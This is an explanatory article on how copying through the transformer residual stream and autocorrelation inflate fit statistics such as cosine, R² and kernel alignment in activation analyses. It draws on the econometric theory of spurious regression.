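# Persistence and Mechanism in Activation Analyses: How to Judge High Predictive Fit on the Residual Stream

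## The residual stream and what a fit statistic measures

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. As a transformer processes text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations, which researchers often study to learn how the network works. A common method is to predict the activations at one layer from those at the layer before, or the activations at one word from those at earlier words. These predictions tend to score very well. However, most of what goes into a layer comes out unchanged, which affects what researchers can conclude about the network from a good score.

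### Tokens, layers and a running sum

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token's vector, called an embedding, in a table. These vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention block brings in information from the vectors of other tokens (only earlier ones, in models that generate text). The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called the feed-forward block, works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

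Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes a new vector of the same length and adds it to the old one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth it is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, and it does no processing of its own. Write h(l) for one token's vector as it enters layer l. In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, the attention block takes a rescaled copy of h(l) and adds its output a(l); the MLP block takes a rescaled copy of that sum and adds its output m(l). Hence

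h(l+1) = h(l) + update(l), where update(l) = a(l) + m(l).

The vector h(l) is the state, and a layer's update is the state after that layer minus the state before it. Persistence is the part of a state that carries over unchanged from the previous layer or from the previous position in the text. Mechanism is the computation that produces the update or makes later layers use an earlier layer's output.

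Here is an invented token with only three entries in its vector, followed through three layers:

| State | Update that produced it | Value | Cosine with the state before |
|---|---|---|---|
| h(0) | none (embedding) | (10, 4, 0) | |
| h(1) | (0, 1, 2) | (10, 5, 2) | 0.98 |
| h(2) | (1, 0, −1) | (11, 5, 1) | 0.99 |
| h(3) | (0, −1, 2) | (11, 4, 3) | 0.98 |

The last column measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 meaning identical directions. By that measure, the vectors hardly change. But the third entry goes from 0 to 2 to 1 to 3, and if later layers depend on that entry, all the important changes are there.

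In the table, the second layer also undoes part of the first layer's work, subtracting 1 from an entry that the first had raised by 2. Elhage and colleagues expected information to stay in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, and saw hints of neurons and attention heads that do this. Deletion turns out to be routine. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the updates of different layers on about 100,000 tokens and found that those of adjacent layers partly oppose each other in five of seven model families, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Updates further apart were mostly unrelated or mildly reinforcing. The state as a whole can therefore persist strongly even though the next layer removes a fair share of what any one layer writes.

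*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that a late state is a sum of contributions, but each contribution, update(l) in the equation above, is a nonlinear function of the states before it. The stream is therefore additive, but a late state is not generally a linear function of an earlier one. If we add a vector v to the stream at layer 10, the state at layer 20 does not simply shift by v, because every update in between changes as well.

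The equation does not hold for every model. BERT, an older network for filling in masked words, rescales the stream after each addition. Some recent models widen the stream into several parallel ones. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) presents both the standard equation and this multi-stream version, in which learned matrices mix the streams from layer to layer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large model of this kind, whose mixing matrices have non-negative entries and rows and columns that each sum to one. That model still carries old content forward, but as weighted averages across streams, so comparing one stream with itself a layer later may understate how much the model carries.

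### Cosine, correlation, least squares and R²

Cosine similarity compares two vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it registers direction and ignores length.

Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity between two lists of numbers after subtracting each list's average, so it ignores constant offsets as well as scale. When the averages are close to zero, the two measures nearly agree. This was the case in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), which compared matrices from different layers of a Gemma model and found that switching measures changed no value by more than about 0.00004.

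A least-squares map is the matrix, often with a constant vector added, that predicts target vectors from source vectors with the smallest total squared error over many example pairs. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) fitted such matrices between every pair of layers in GPT-2 and BERT, using one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, and scored them on 3,000 other sentences. Scoring on new data matters because a matrix for a GPT-2 model with 1,600-entry states has 2.56 million free parameters, so it can fit chance patterns in the training data.

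R² scores a predictor. For a single entry of the target vector it is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the target from its mean).

A value of 1 means no error, 0 means the predictor does no better than always guessing the target's average over all tokens, and a negative value means it does worse. That guess is the same for every token, which makes it a very weak baseline for activations.

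The lists (1, 2, 3) and (101, 102, 103) show how much the measures can differ. Their correlation is exactly 1 and their cosine is 0.93. Using the first list unchanged to predict the second gives an R² of −14,999. A least-squares fit with a constant term adds 100 to each value, which gives an R² of 1.

States have many entries, and the R² of a whole vector depends on how one averages over them. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) weights each entry by its variance, while Yom Din and colleagues weight all entries equally. If a target has one entry with variance 100 that the map predicts perfectly and another with variance 1 that it cannot predict at all, the variance-weighted R² is 0.99 and the equal-weighted R² is 0.5. Real activations have similarly uneven variances. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) found an entry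 in the output of one GPT-2 MLP block with about a hundred times the median variance, and therefore reported both the median R² over entries and the weighted R². Whipp also showed that the fitting procedure can make R² too low. A linear map trained by 3,000 small gradient steps reached an R² of about 0.25 on a block where the exact least-squares solution reaches 0.95.

### What an R² of 0.99 could support

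Suppose someone fits a least-squares map from a model's states at layer 10 to its states at layer 11 and reports an R² of 0.99 on fresh text. If the updates are small compared with the variation in states from token to token, the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, also scores about 0.99. Least squares can choose that matrix, so the fitted map may only copy its input. The high score therefore does not establish that layer 10 performs a nearly linear operation or that the fitted matrix describes it.

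Someone might cite an R² of 0.99 to support any of three claims. The first is that the state at layer 11 is predictable from the state at layer 10. An R² of 0.99 on fresh data establishes this, at least for the high-variance entries.

Being able to predict layer 11's state from layer 10's does not show that the state is carried, meaning that layer 11 holds what layer 10 held, in the same place. If a layer rotates every two-entry state by 90 degrees, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), a least-squares map recovers the rotation exactly and scores 1, although the cosine between the old and new states is 0. Testing whether a state is carried requires comparing it directly with the previous layer's state, without a fitted matrix.

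People usually want to claim that they understand the layer's computation. That requires evidence about the update, but R² on the state can depend almost entirely on other things. Whipp fitted linear maps to what each MLP block of GPT-2 writes, rather than to the state after the write, and found that R² ranged from 0.996 in one block down to 0.22 in another. A high R² on the state is compatible with either value. Even the 0.996 is only evidence about what that block writes for a given input, and no regression between neighbouring layers can show what later layers do with that output.

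### Persistence through depth

Measurements in real models show strong persistence. Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between states at neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school mathematics problems and found that it was very high for every pair, often close to 1. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) also reports similarities above 0.95 across, for example, layers 23 to 28 of one model.

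States become less similar as the layers between them increase. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports that in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, states at neighbouring layers are alike, but the final state has low cosine similarity with states from early layers. The exception is the "sink" token, on which attention concentrates and whose state barely changes direction after a certain layer. An average that includes sink tokens will overstate how persistent the other tokens' states are.

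Both the residual addition and anisotropy can produce these cosines. Anisotropy, the explanation Csordás and colleagues give, is the tendency of a transformer's states to crowd into a narrow range of directions whatever the token. For example, the vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9999, but once the shared part (100, 0, 0) is subtracted, their cosine is 0. A large offset shared by all tokens pushes every cosine towards 1, whether or not a layer preserves what is particular to one token. R² avoids this problem because it measures variation around the mean.

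Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, compared layers by centred kernel alignment. This score, from 0 to 1, measures whether texts that lie close together at one layer also lie close together at another, after each layer's average is subtracted. Across thirteen models, 403 of the 417 pairs of neighbouring layers scored 0.8 or more, so persistence is more than a shared offset. The evidence is somewhat indirect, though. The score ignores rotations, so it would also be high for the quarter-turn layer described above. Usama and Jung also averaged the states over all the tokens of each text before comparing them, which removes much of the difference between tokens. Similarity between non-adjacent layers varies widely across models. In SmolLM3-3B, 555 of 595 such pairs reach 0.8, compared with only 114 of 595 in Qwen3-4B, which has the same depth.

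We can expect persistence to strengthen with depth because the residual stream is a growing sum. Csordás and colleagues explain that in an untrained network, every block writes a vector of the same expected length, so as the state grows longer, each update turns it by a smaller angle. Training could compensate by enlarging the later updates, but weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, discourages that. In the trained Llama 3.1 70B, the size of updates relative to the state stays fairly steady through the first half of the layers, shrinks sharply near the middle, and grows again only in the last few. Experiments that skip layers address the separate question of whether layers with small updates matter little.

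A high cosine between states at two layers doesn't guarantee that copying the earlier state gives a high R², especially across many layers, because R² also depends on length. In the 46-layer Gemma model studied in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, the average length of the state rises from roughly 940 at the bottom to 19,400 at layer 31 and 42,900 at the top. Even if a state kept its direction exactly from layer 31 to the top, with a cosine of 1, an unscaled copy would be less than half as long as the target. In BERT, where the plain equation fails, Yom Din and colleagues found that the unmodified state was useless as a prediction between most pairs of layers.

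### Persistence along the text

Activations also persist from token to token. At a given layer, neighbouring tokens have similar states because attention brings in earlier content and because text stays on a topic for a while. But each token starts from its own embedding, and its state is not defined as the previous token's state plus an update.

In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured the autocorrelation of activations in five open models. They standardised the activations to have mean zero and average squared length one, then averaged the dot product between states a given number of tokens apart. This autocorrelation decays more slowly in deeper layers. Part of it comes from the passage's average state, which is constant throughout the passage and remains when the tokens' activations are shuffled. With that average removed, the total autocorrelation no longer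 rises through all the layers but roughly levels off in the second half. The remaining autocorrelation depends on word order. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a consistent result for features, which are directions in activation space that a separate network has learned to pick out. Once a feature becomes active, its trace fades more slowly over the following tokens in natural documents than in a shuffled control.

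In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the states of the 500 preceding tokens can account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in the current token's state. Only a small part of this would be expected by chance, since 500 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would capture about 12 per cent of the variance of a vector with no preferred direction.

Depth and text position raise different statistical problems. Through depth, the target is a sum that includes the predictor as one of its terms. There are only some tens of steps, and each layer computes a different function, but a researcher can repeat the measurement on thousands of unrelated texts, so sample size is seldom a problem. The main problem is that R² uses a weak baseline, so a model can score well by predicting what the architecture carries forward anyway. Along the text, a single document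 supplies a long series of tokens that are not independent. A thousand consecutive tokens may hold only as much evidence as a few dozen independent ones, so a significance test that counts them as a thousand will find relations that do not exist. A random split into training and test tokens also puts near-duplicates on both sides. Lubana and colleagues found that the autocorrelation changes with position, so one estimate for a whole document may describe neither its beginning nor its end.

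## How much fit copying alone produces

The simplest prediction of a layer's output is that it equals the layer's input. This is the copy baseline, also known as the identity or persistence baseline. It has no parameters to fit and uses no knowledge of the network, so its score shows how much of a high R² copying alone produces. In the simplest case, the score depends only on the size of the update relative to the state.

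### One layer

Let a layer's states have variance V, summed over all entries of the vector, and let its updates have variance rV. Assume for now that both average to zero over tokens and that the updates are uncorrelated with the states. Variances of uncorrelated quantities add, so the next state has variance (1 + r)V. The copy baseline misses exactly the update, so its squared error is rV. Therefore

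R² = 1 − rV / ((1 + r)V) = 1 / (1 + r).

If the update is at a right angle to the state, the two form the legs of a right triangle whose hypotenuse is the new state. The new state is √(1 + r) times as long as the old one, so the cosine between them is 1/√(1 + r), the square root of R².

Suppose the update is pure noise with a tenth of the state's length. Then r is 0.1 squared, or 0.01, which gives an R² of 0.990 and a cosine of 0.995. Fitting a matrix by least squares can't improve on this, because the noise can't be predicted from the state, so the best matrix is the identity. R² would also be 0.990 if the update were the result of a complex calculation that the model's answer depended on, provided it had the same size and no linear relation to the state.

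The state can change more between layers than a high cosine suggests. *Deja Vu* (2023) reports a median cosine above 0.95 between consecutive layers in every OPT model it tested, and attributes this to states being much longer than updates. By the formula, a cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an r of 0.108, which means the update is about a third as long as the state.

### Many layers

Suppose each of k layers adds an update that is uncorrelated with all earlier states and has r times the variance of the layer's input. The variance of the state therefore grows by a factor of 1 + r at each layer, and copying the first state to predict the last gives R² = (1 + r)^−k.

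| Length of update relative to state | r | Cosine, one layer | R², one layer | R², ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.905 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.958 | 0.917 | 0.422 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.894 | 0.800 | 0.107 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.500 | 0.001 |

In the first row, ten layers of pure noise still leave an R² above 0.9.

If updates instead keep the same absolute size, copying predicts the next layer better as depth increases. After j equal-sized, uncorrelated updates, the state has j times the variance of one update, so copying layer i to predict layer j gives an R² of i/j. This is 0.5 from layer 1 to layer 2, 0.91 from layer 10 to 11 and 0.99 from layer 79 to 80. *ResiDual* (2023) proves a matching result for independent random updates, where the typical difference between the normalised states of neighbouring layers shrinks in proportion to 1/√k at depth k.

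*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) derives the same ratio i/j for centred kernel alignment, the similarity score that Usama and Jung used. Nearly all of Usama and Jung's pairs of neighbouring layers scored at least 0.8, but updates that were equal in size and unrelated to each other would be enough to give every such pair from layer 4 onwards a score of 0.8 or higher.

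In a 32-layer network, equal and uncorrelated updates would give neighbouring layers an average similarity of 0.90. Real models are somewhat more persistent. Gahtan and colleagues measured 0.964 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.988 in OLMo-2-7B, both of which have 32 layers. They also computed an "effective depth", which combines the similarities of all pairs of layers into one number. Divided by the number of layers, it is 1 if the layers are unrelated and 1/32 (0.031) if they are all alike. This ratio was 0.037 for OLMo-2-7B after training and 0.036 with random weights. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.046 after training and 0.035 with random weights, so its layers were more alike before training. These differences look small partly because all the values are close to the minimum, but an untrained network clearly produces strong persistence too.

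The formula assumes that updates are uncorrelated, but Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring updates partly cancel, which makes copying over several layers more accurate. If ten updates each have a hundredth of the first state's variance, V, and are uncorrelated, the total change has variance 0.10V and copying gives an R² of 0.909. A correlation of −0.2 between neighbours, in line with their measurements, cuts the variance of the change to 0.064V and raises R² to 0.940. However, only nine of the 45 pairs are neighbours, and a correlation of +0.05 among the other 36 would exactly offset this gain. Some distant updates mildly reinforce one another, so the formula could err in either direction over long spans. The cancellation also seems to be learned, since it was absent early in the training of OLMo 7B and appeared about a fifth of the way through.

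Gahtan and colleagues, by contrast, attribute most of the extra similarity between states to correlated updates. The two findings are compatible because kernel alignment ignores rotations, including sign reversal, so an update that undoes the previous one counts as similar to it.

### Growing states and scaled copies

Uncorrelated updates lengthen the state slowly. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives that the sum of L independent vectors of length 1 has an expected squared length of L, so its length is about √L. Updates that point partly along the state lengthen it faster. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) note in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that the length can grow about in proportion to the number of layers early in training, when layer outputs point roughly the same way as the embedding.

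Equal, uncorrelated updates would add the same amount of squared length at every layer. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* reports average lengths for Gemma, including 3,300 at layer 12. The squares of these lengths increase by roughly 0.8 million per layer up to layer 12, 19 million per layer from there to layer 31, and 105 million per layer after that. Gemma's updates must therefore grow with depth, align with the state, or both.

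In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the cosine between update and state is near zero at the first layer, briefly positive, then mostly negative for the rest of the first half of the network, and positive in the second half. They interpret negative values as erasing features and positive values as strengthening them, but note that the cosine doesn't show anything new that a layer writes at the same time. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports that updates are nearly orthogonal to the state in the middle layers and increasingly aligned with it later.

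To handle alignment, split the update into a multiple of the state, a, and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the state and has variance sV. The next state is then (1 + a) times the old state, plus the remainder. A plain copy misses both parts of the update, while a copy multiplied by 1 + a misses only the remainder:

R² of the plain copy = (1 + 2a) / ((1 + a)² + s)

R² of the scaled copy = (1 + a)² / ((1 + a)² + s).

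With a = 0.1 and s = 0.01, the plain copy scores 0.984 over one layer and the scaled copy 0.992. Over ten such layers, the plain copy drops to 0.57 while the scaled copy still scores 0.92. The remainder can be pure noise in both cases. Fitting one scaling factor could therefore look like a large improvement over copying while capturing only growth.

If every state in Gemma kept its direction and only stretched by the ratio of the two layers' average state lengths, a plain copy would score 0.70 from layer 31 to the final layer and 0.04 from layer 0 to the final layer. A scaled copy would score 1 in both cases.

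A scaled copy implies nearly the same thing about mechanism as a plain copy, because each block reads a rescaled version of the state. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that the next block's calculation depends far more on the state's direction than on its length. Figliolia and Millidge emphasise that stretching the state mainly makes later updates turn it less.

Copying alone still produces a high fit when the state stops growing. The model in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) divides the running sum by the square root of the number of sublayers (attention or MLP blocks) that have contributed to it. If the sublayer outputs are independent and equal in size, as the report assumes, the state's length stays constant. But at the hundredth sublayer, the new state is 0.995 times the old state plus a tenth of the new output, so a copy of the old state, plain or scaled,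 predicts the new one with a score of about 0.99.

### When a few coordinates dominate

The analysis so far uses a single ratio for the whole vector, but in real models a few entries can be hundreds of times larger than the rest. An outlier dimension, or rogue dimension, is an entry that is unusually large across many tokens. A massive activation is an extreme value that appears on particular tokens, usually the first one in the text.

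A large average affects the cosine most directly. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found an entry with an average of 180 in the final layer of XLNet, an older language model with 768 entries per state. The other entries averaged −0.084, with a standard deviation of 0.77. Two otherwise unrelated tokens that both had 180 in that entry would have a cosine of about 0.99. The large average can also inflate R² if someone measures the target's variation from zero instead of from each entry's mean. If the large entry stayed at 180, predicting the average vector for every token would score about 0.99 this way, but 0 on the correct version of R².

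Subtracting the mean doesn't help when a large entry also varies a lot, because that entry dominates any pooled (variance-weighted) R². *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) reports a linearity score of 0.99 based on pooled errors of this kind.

Here is an invented layer with two entries per state and four equally common tokens:

| Token | State before | State after |
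|---|---|---|
| A | (100, 1) | (100, −1) |
| B | (−100, 1) | (−100, 1) |
| C | (100, −1) | (100, 1) |
| D | (−100, −1) | (−100, −1) |

The layer follows an exact rule. It flips the sign of the second entry when the first is positive, and otherwise changes nothing. Copying the input gives a pooled R² of 0.9998, but its R² for the second entry alone is −1, which is worse than guessing the mean. The best linear map has a pooled R² of 0.9999, yet it predicts the only entry the layer changes no better than guessing the mean (an R² of 0), because the new second entry is uncorrelated with either of the old entries.

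An entry can have a large variance without being important to the model. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual entries to zero in four models and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. The entries that dominated the cosine were not the ones that mattered most to the predictions. In BERT's layer 11, one entry accounted for nearly all the variation in cosine. Without it, the cosines from the remaining 767 entries explained under 5 per cent of the variance in the original ones. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each entry by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the invented layer, that would lower the best linear map's R² from 0.9999 to 0.5.

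A single token can dominate the variance in the same way. Llama-3.1-8B places a fixed marker at the start of each text, and because no token precedes it, its state at a given layer is always the same. Gahtan and colleagues found that at layer 2 this state is about 310 times as long as those at other positions. If every text has 1,000 tokens and the other states have length 1, the difference between first tokens and the rest contributes about 96 to the variance, and everything else contributes at most 1. A predictor given only whether a token came first would score an R² of 0.99, even though it couldn't distinguish the other 999 tokens from one another.

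Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove in general that when one token's state vector is far longer than all the others combined, a single direction must hold nearly all of the squared length in the text. They also tested the cause in Llama 3 8B by removing what the first layer's MLP block writes to the first token. That token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others. The entropy of the states, which is low when a few directions dominate, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. The intervention also eliminated the attention sink, so these large values have a function.

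Massive activations distort R² further because they persist across layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer, after which residual connections carry them onward. Copying the previous layer's activations therefore gives a very low R² at the layer where they first appear and a very high R² afterwards, regardless of what happens to the other tokens.

How much this matters depends on the model. Gahtan and colleagues found a first-token ratio of about 203 in Mistral-7B but only 1.5 in OLMo-2-7B. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In models with such large values in the middle layers, one or two directions can account for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance there. OLMo-2-7B's largest values reach only 30 to 40, and it takes hundreds of directions to account for the same share of its variance. The proportion of the state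 that a given pooled R² describes can therefore range from almost none to almost all across models.

### Fitting a map to too few tokens

How much R² a fitted matrix gains from chance patterns depends on the number of tokens. To predict one entry of the target, a linear map uses one coefficient for each of the d entries in the source state, plus a constant. If source and target are unrelated and the n tokens are independent, the expected R² on the tokens used for fitting is

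d / (n − 1).

For a state with 4,096 entries, the R² expected on the training data from overfitting alone is 0.82 with 5,000 tokens, 0.10 with 41,000 and 0.01 with 410,000. With 4,097 tokens, the fit is perfect whatever the data. Predicting all 4,096 entries of the target does not reduce this overfitting, because each entry gets its own set of coefficients.

When copying already gives a high score, this inflation is hard to notice. In the earlier example of a noise update with r = 0.01, a matrix fitted on twice as many tokens as the state has entries absorbs about half of the noise. Its R² on those tokens is 0.995, compared with 0.990 for copying. On fresh tokens, its error is about twice that of copying, assuming normally distributed states, and its R² falls to 0.980. Fitting the update itself on the same tokens would give an R² of about 0.5, even though the update is entirely noise.

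Similarity scores have a related bias. Gahtan and colleagues generated unrelated random states with 1,024 entries for 10,000 samples and found an average kernel alignment of 0.093 between neighbouring layers, where the true value is 0. The expected value for such data is close to d/(n + d), which would be 0.34 for states with 5,120 entries, the widest in their study. Real states concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which lowers this figure. This concentration does not reduce the bias of a least-squares fit, because the fit can use a direction with tiny variance as easily as one with large variance.

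Razzhigaev and colleagues compute their linearity score on the same tokens they use to fit its error-minimising matrix, which inflates the score unless there are far more tokens than the matrix has entries. Scoring on fresh text removes this bias. Adding tokens from the same document helps less than the formula suggests, because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

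## Spurious regression between unrelated persistent series

The formula d/(n − 1) assumes that the n observations are independent. When each observation in a sequence resembles the last, a single predictor can reach a high R² on an unrelated series, and the result will often pass the usual significance test. Economists call this spurious regression. The theory of spurious regression concerns two series, neither of which contains the other, but a layer's output contains its input, so the theory does not cover every analysis of activations.

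### Yule's nonsense correlations

From 1866 to 1911, the share of marriages held in the Church of England fell, and so did the death rate. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, found a correlation of 0.9512 between the two over these 46 years. For unrelated data, the usual standard error of a correlation is 1/√46, or 0.147. The observed value was 6.45 standard errors from zero, so a coincidence would be practically impossible by this formula. Yule still considered the correlation a coincidence and concluded that the formula must be badly wrong for data of this kind. He rejected the explanation that both series depended on time, because time is not a cause.

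The formula assumes that each observation is independent of the one before, and neither series came close to that. To see how much this mattered, Yule generated unrelated series of ten values by drawing playing cards and numbered counters, then calculated 600 correlations for each type of series. When the values were independent draws, only four of the 600 correlations lay beyond ±0.8. He then used running totals of the draws. These are random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus an independent shock. With these series, 71 correlations (12 per cent) lay beyond ±0.8, and the standard deviation of all 600 was 0.51 instead of 0.32. For smoother series, in which one rise tends to follow another, 58 per cent lay beyond ±0.8, and correlations near zero were among the least common.

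Yule's explanation was that short samples of these series tend to slope up or down. Suppose the first of ten independent draws is 1,000 above the sample's average. The expected value of each of the other nine is then about 111 below the average, so they show no trend. If the first value of a ten-value random walk is 1,000 above the average, the expected values fall steadily, and the last is about 579 below it. Most samples of a random walk therefore slope one way or the other, and two sloping series are strongly correlated, positively if they slope the same way and negatively if they don't.

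Yule thought that random walks only made correlations more scattered than the formula implies, and he used the word "nonsense" only for the smoother series. Later results show that random walks are a more serious problem than he thought.

### Regressions on random walks

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, moved from correlations to the regressions that economists were fitting to series such as prices and incomes. They generated a random walk of 50 values and regressed it on one to five unrelated random walks. They tested the null hypothesis of no relationship at the 5 per cent level, which should produce a false finding in one run out of 20. They did this 100 times for each number of predictors, and also ran the regressions on the changes from one value to the next.

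| Unrelated predictors | Levels: null rejected | Levels: R² | Levels: Durbin–Watson | Changes: null rejected | Changes: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 0.32 | 8% | 0.004 |
| 2 | 78% | 0.34 | 0.46 | 4% | 0.001 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.46 | 0.55 | 2% | −0.007 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 10% | 0.006 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 | 0.88 | 6% | 0.012 |

The R² values are averages of the corrected R², which adjusts for the number of predictors and should average zero when they are unrelated to the outcome. Ordinary overfitting therefore can't explain the 0.59. Even the uncorrected R² would be only about 0.10 with five unrelated predictors and 50 independent observations.

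The t-statistic is a coefficient divided by its standard error, and researchers usually call a coefficient significant when t is above about 2. In another 100 runs with one predictor, the average size of t was 4.5, compared with the 0.8 expected from independent data. Granger and Newbold calculated that t would have to reach 11.2 for the relationship to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

Regressions on the changes still rejected the null too often, in 7 to 13 per cent of runs, when Granger and Newbold added independent noise to each random walk.

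The Durbin–Watson statistic in the table is a warning sign. It uses the residuals, which are the errors e(t) that the regression leaves at each step:

d = sum of (e(t) − e(t−1))² / sum of e(t)²

If neighbouring residuals have a correlation of ρ, d is about 2(1 − ρ), so it is close to 2 when the residuals are uncorrelated and falls towards 0 as they become more persistent. Granger and Newbold came across an equation with an R² of 0.99 and a d of 0.093, which implies a ρ of about 0.95. They argued that a d this low means the equation is mis-specified, whatever its R².

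Giles (2006) recalls in *Spurious Regressions with Time-Series Data* that students soon came to identify a spurious regression by an R² larger than d, a rule he considers rather simplistic. Granger and Newbold's results support him, since the average R² is smaller than the average d in every row of the table, even though none of the relationships is real.

Granger and Newbold also give a real example, which they admit is extreme. Sheppard regressed UK consumption on autonomous expenditure (spending that does not depend on current income) and the money stock for 1947 to 1962. The regression in levels had a corrected R² of 0.99 and a d of 0.59, while the regression in yearly changes had a corrected R² of −0.03 and a d of 2.21. The excellent fit in levels thus came from the long-run course of the series and did not help explain why consumption rose more in some years than in others. Money could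 still affect consumption, because Sheppard had only 15 yearly changes and an effect could take longer than a year.

### Why longer series do not help

Two invented walks each start at 0 and take 16 steps, up or down by 1. The first goes down at steps 3, 7, 11 and 15, and the second at steps 2, 5, 11 and 14. The correlation between their steps is exactly 0, but the correlation between their heights is 0.94 because each walk happened to go up three times as often as down. Few random walks climb this steadily, but most drift in one direction for long stretches, and two such drifts will either match or oppose each other.

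A random walk also supplies much less evidence than its length suggests. Every shock stays in the series permanently, a property called a unit root. The 50th value is the sum of 50 shocks, 49 of which already make up the 49th value, so it adds much less information about whether two walks move together than an independent observation would. If the predictor has no effect, the true errors are the target minus a constant, so they wander as much as the target does. The usual standard error is calculated as if the errors were independent, which makes it far too small.

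A larger sample does not fix this, as it would with most data, because a random walk of 5,000 steps, shrunk to the size of a 50-step one, looks statistically the same, with a few large swings and many smaller ones on top. The correlation between two unrelated walks therefore varies about as much at 5,000 steps as at 50. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (Ernst and Huang, 2025) reports a calculation by Ernst, Shepp and Wyner that the variance of this correlation approaches 0.2405 as the walks get longer. Because the correlation averages zero, 0.2405 is also the average R² for long walks. By the formula d/(n − 1) with d = 1, about five independent observations would give the same average.

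Phillips (1985), in *Understanding Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, worked out the theory behind Granger and Newbold's simulations. He proved that as two unrelated random walks get longer, the t-statistic grows without limit and the Durbin–Watson statistic goes to zero. R² does not go to zero. It settles into a fixed distribution, so its value depends on which two paths chance has produced. Ventosa-Santaulària (2009), in *Spurious Regression*, gives the rate at which t grows as √n. This follows from the relation between t and the correlation r when there is one predictor:

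t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

If r stays around 0.5 however long the series are, the t-statistic is about 4 with 50 observations and about 41 with 5,000. Collecting more data therefore makes the false relationship look more certain but doesn't shrink the correlation.

Some high correlations between random walks reflect a real link. Economists call two series cointegrated when they follow the same underlying random walk. Ventosa-Santaulària explains that least squares estimates then approach the true values faster than they do with ordinary data. A high R² between levels can therefore occur with or without a real link. He also recounts an example from Plosser and Schwert, who regressed the logarithm of nominal income on the logarithm of accumulated sunspots and obtained an R² of 0.82.

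### Autocorrelated series that return to their average

Many autocorrelated series are stationary, which means they keep returning to a fixed average. In the simplest kind, each value is φ times the previous value plus a new shock, with φ between 0 and 1. Each shock then fades by the same proportion at every step instead of lasting forever.

Granger and Newbold quote a formula from the statistician M. G. Kendall for two unrelated series of this kind, with coefficients φ and φ*. Over n observations, the variance of their correlation is approximately

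(1/n) × (1 + φφ*) / (1 − φφ*).

For independent observations, the second fraction is 1. With 20 observations and both coefficients at 0.9, it is about 9.5, which raises the expected R² from 0.05 to about 0.48. Granger and Newbold point out that with 20 observations and coefficients above 0.86, the distribution of the correlation cannot have a single peak at zero.

Dividing n by the second fraction gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. Here are the results for two unrelated series of 1,000 values with the same coefficient:

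| φ | Equivalent independent observations | Expected R² | False findings at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 600 | 0.002 | 13% |
| 0.75 | 280 | 0.004 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 105 | 0.010 | 53% |
| 0.97 | 30 | 0.033 | 73% |

The last column uses a result from *Spurious Regressions with Stationary Series* (1998), in which Granger, Hyung and Jeon proved that the variance of the t-statistic converges to Kendall's second fraction. The rate of false findings therefore stays about the same as the series get longer. In their simulations with φ at 0.75, it was 29 per cent with 100 observations and 31 per cent with 10,000.

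Ernst and Huang show that the correlation between stationary series of this kind shrinks towards zero roughly in proportion to 1/√n, and R² shrinks with it. With φ at 0.75 and 10,000 observations, the expected R² is 0.0004, although the test still gives a false positive in three cases out of ten. Autocorrelation that dies out can therefore cause false significance at any sample size, but it can't give one unrelated predictor a high R² over a series much longer than the autocorrelation lasts.

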